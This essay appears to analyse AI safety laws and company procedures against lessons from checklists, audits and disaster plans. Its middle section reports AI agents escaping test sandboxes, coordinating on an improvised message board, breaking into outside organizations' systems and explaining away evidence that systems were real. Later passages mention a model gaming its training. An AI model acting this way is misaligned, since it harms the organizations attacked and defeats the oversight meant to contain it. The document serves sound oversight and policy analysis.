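Checklists and required safety plans worked best in other fields under five conditions. People knew the hazard in advance, such as bacteria on a catheter. Research had already shown that certain steps worked, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut. Staff repeated the task often enough for the steps to become habit, and they soon learned whether results were improving. They also cared enough about the result to take the steps seriously. Many English intensive care staff did not take them seriously when a program looked like one more order from above.

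Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time, so they are only a rough guide. Factories under state planning laws had no list of proven steps, and many planned unwillingly, yet their reported toxic releases fell more than elsewhere. But little evidence from other fields supports a duty that meets none of the five conditions.

### Four duties against five conditions

| | Securing model weights | Testing before release | Reporting incidents | Publishing a safety framework |
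| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known hazard | Yes, mainly theft | Clear for hacking, unclear for misalignment | Only the kinds of incident the law anticipates | A short list of catastrophes |
| Steps already shown to work | Many, from ordinary computer security | Some, for finding common failures | Few | None that anyone has measured |
| Frequent repetition | Daily | Many test runs, few releases | Rare | Yearly review |
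| Prompt outcome data | From practice attacks, though a real theft can go unnoticed | Quick scores, but slow evidence of whether they predict real use | Slow | Hardly any |
| Users who want the result | Yes, since theft hurts the developer | Partly, since a bad result can delay a release | Often not | Mixed |

Securing model weights is the closest of the four to a surgical checklist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists measures that a security engineer at a bank would recognize. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify one another's identity. An inspector could check each of these without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to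 security, reliability and privacy, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work. It started this effort in April 2026 because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, so it evidently wanted better security.

The comparison is limited because thieves, unlike bacteria, study the checklist. A list of security steps would therefore need revision far more often than the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, especially now that AI models can search for gaps.

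Testing a model before release is only partly like following a checklist. Before every test, engineers can confirm that the test environment has no internet connection and that someone is monitoring it. But deciding whether the results show that the model is safe enough to release is closer to Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX, where one wrong judgment undermined every later step.

Incident reporting barely resembles a checklist, since nobody can list in advance what we will learn from an unexpected event. The hospitals in Senegal and Mali that reviewed maternal deaths are a closer precedent, but they examined their own cases in depth and could act on what they found. California's emergency office gets only a short description of an incident and can't order changes.

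A safety framework is most like the plans that factories wrote for toxic chemicals. That precedent suggests frameworks will help companies find cheap improvements they had overlooked, but it gives little reason to expect frameworks to make a company delay a profitable model.

The checklist studies provide the least evidence about frameworks and incident reports, which are the core of the American state laws. A fixed list of steps would have the best support for securing unreleased model weights, but SB 53 requires only that a developer describe its approach to securing them.

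### Agents that got out of their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had safety frameworks, monitoring tools and staff who worked on these problems, so the incidents are a hard test of written procedures. The procedures didn't prevent the break-ins at either company. OpenAI's procedures produced several warning signs, but staff didn't stop the tests for long enough. Anthropic's did little more than preserve the records that the company later used to find out what had happened.

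OpenAI set up its hacking tests to run in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The table combines that account with details from OpenAI's longer technical report, as covered by Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

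| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Staff opened a security incident after agents had caused an outage | They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests |
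| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated and traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents the next day |

OpenAI had seen three signs of trouble by the time the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. It mainly lacked a firm rule about who had to stop a test and when. OpenAI has since tightened its incident response plan. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have made stopping more likely on June 27 if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

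OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It ran the software on many training runs but not on these tests. The company found that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. Even so, an engineer following a checklist could have checked whether the software was running.

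Anthropic's failure was simpler. The test instructions given to Claude stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic began looking for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It found three incidents within a day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

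The earliest incident occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic generally reviewed such tests by checking a sample of transcripts afterward, and these tests were outside its closest monitoring.

Checklists are good at preventing this kind of mistake. The hazard was obvious, and testing the connection before starting would have shown at once whether the environment was isolated. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

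Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. OpenAI's experience supports this step. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

A checklist would have helped less with the flaws that let OpenAI's agents out, because it can't include faults that nobody has discovered. It also wouldn't have corrected the models' conduct. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it believed the systems were simulated. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

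The incidents did not trigger SB 53's duty to report, so the law played almost no part in this. Both companies disclosed them voluntarily, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had published. Voluntary disclosure left gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report omitted the instructions it had given the agents, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report of another, undisclosed OpenAI incident in May involving a German website. European regulators can demand answers, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is still assessing both companies' replies.

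### Safety clutter

Procedures may achieve too little, and some researchers argue that they can also do harm. In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and his colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for documents, roles and routines that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. Clutter takes time away from useful precautions and teaches staff to treat all safety rules as a formality. It builds up when several rules demand the same thing, when a rule made for one dangerous job spreads to harmless ones, or when a rule goes into needless detail.

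Clutter also tends to grow. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary by the Australian professional body AIHS, reports that companies easily add requirements after an accident but struggle to remove them. Some of the clutter rested on false assumptions, such as the belief that a low overall injury rate means a low risk of serious injury, a mistake BP's managers also made at Texas City.

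From January 2027, a developer that discovers a serious incident may owe separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, some of them within 72 hours. Engineers would be writing the first of these while still trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest accepting a simple notice at first and the details once the company has the incident under control.

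Too many checks can also overwhelm the people who have to act on them. Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it trains models on. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments too fast for reviewers to keep up. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the process, and during this work it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The original checks had some value, but the company had not given reviewers enough time to use them well.

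Defenders can reply that companies and regulators should remove steps with no demonstrated use. WorkSafe Queensland, an Australian workplace regulator, hosted a talk that urged managers to find out how people really use their safety procedures. This is good advice for paperwork. If California's emergency office could not name anything it had done with two years of quarterly risk summaries, the state should change the summaries, hire someone to analyze them, or drop the duty.

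Removing a check because it has found nothing is risky when the check guards against rare events. Suppose that one test environment in 1,000 has an open internet connection. An engineer who checks 100 environments has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and a manager might then conclude that the check was clutter. The manager could judge the check better by leaving harmless connections open in a few environments and seeing whether the engineer finds them.

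### Audits as rituals

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related danger in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors looked less at an organization's work and more at whether it had a system for controlling that work. Organizations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. An audit could then reassure everyone without revealing much, and when something went wrong, people usually demanded more audits.

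Illinois's future audits fit this description closely, because the auditor will have to check whether a developer followed its own framework and has good internal controls. One reply is that independent verifiers should also examine the evidence on risk and be free to reject the developer's conclusion.

METR's work shows that an outside audit of an AI company can be more than a ritual. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, after its own search had missed those transcripts.

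But METR published that review in May, months after the public release of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model it covered. The review could improve the next risk report, but it came too late to affect the release.

Verifiers also depend on what the company knows. In a separate review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody at METR or Anthropic then knew that an early version of the same model had broken into a real organization's systems during a test in January. That version ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that a verifier can rely on an absence of known incidents that is partly due to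 nobody having looked for them.

Independent verification is therefore a good answer to Power only if verifiers can see raw records, start work before release, and publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the test incidents comes fairly close to meeting the first condition, since METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and staff may share confidential information. OpenAI gave its investigators much less access. No American state law yet guarantees an outside reviewer all three conditions.

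### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans for disasters that nobody really knows how to handle "fantasy documents". One of his examples was a plan in which the oil industry assured officials that crews could respond quickly to a major spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and recover much of the oil. The plan helped persuade people that the tanker traffic was safe enough to allow. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the cleanup equipment was out of service, and crews started late and recovered only a small share of the oil.

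AI frameworks could have the same effect, since they describe responses to events that no company has experienced. Readers may also find a framework more reassuring than its wording justifies. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported, a watchdog thought OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage, but OpenAI said the watchdog had misread it.

A defender can answer Clarke by checking whether a plan changes decisions. A fantasy document never stops anyone from doing what they already planned to do, but some AI procedures have. In February 2026, after seeing signs that a model was learning to game its training, Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and the company paused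 some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place.

The Astra pause is the better example, because OpenAI had written the threshold before it knew which model would reach it. But the pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when California's attorney general was already investigating, so nobody can tell whether the threshold would have stopped the work under less scrutiny. On June 27, before the public was paying attention, an alert failed to stop a test.

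Counting pauses would also be misleading, because a company that never pauses may have either safe models or weak procedures, and if regulators rewarded pauses, companies could stage ones that barely disrupted their work. Surprise drills would be more informative. OpenAI could send realistic false alerts to its on-call staff and record how often they paused the activity within 30 minutes. If they did so in all 30 drills, the 3/n rule would put their failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, as long as they couldn't tell a drill from a real alert. Drills would also provide frequent repetition and prompt data on results, two of the conditions that helped surgical checklists.

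### What a duty to "mitigate" leaves undecided

If a law tells developers to mitigate risks, any reduction counts. A developer whose filter cuts the share of successful grid attacks from 60% to 50% has mitigated the risk, even though the model still helps half of the attackers. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* makes this complaint about the third draft of the European Union's code of practice. The word "appropriate" appeared 107 times in the draft's safety and security section, and the article asks who would decide what it meant.

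Its example involves running 100 copies of a model on a dangerous engineering project. It is unclear whether the developer would have to pause training if six copies succeeded, or even if 60 did. The magazine mainly feared officials who would demand endless tests, and compared them with regulators who had made nuclear power too expensive. People who worry about lax officials have just as much reason to object, because a regulator could use the same word to accept almost anything. The final code has a similar gap, since it requires risks to be acceptable but sets no numerical threshold.

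The defenders' best reply is to admit all this openly. A law can state that nobody has agreed on a safe level of risk and that compliance does not prove a model safe. California's SB 53 comes fairly close. It only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, in the words of an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That wording implies less than "mitigate" would, so it is less likely to mislead.

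Few people read committee analyses, though, and a developer can truthfully advertise that it complies with the country's leading AI safety law. Disclaimers may not correct the impression that its AI is therefore safe. In a 2010 experiment on advertisements for American mutual funds, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha found that the standard warning about past performance had no effect on investors, but a blunter warning that high returns usually don't last did.

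An AI developer could likewise state plainly what danger remains. For example, it could report that six of 100 copies of its model completed the project, and explain why it considered it acceptable to release the model anyway. The figure might be a poor guide to real harm, and developers would be tempted to choose tests that make their models look safe. But if a competitor had held back a model after two copies completed the project, legislators and customers could ask both companies to explain the difference.
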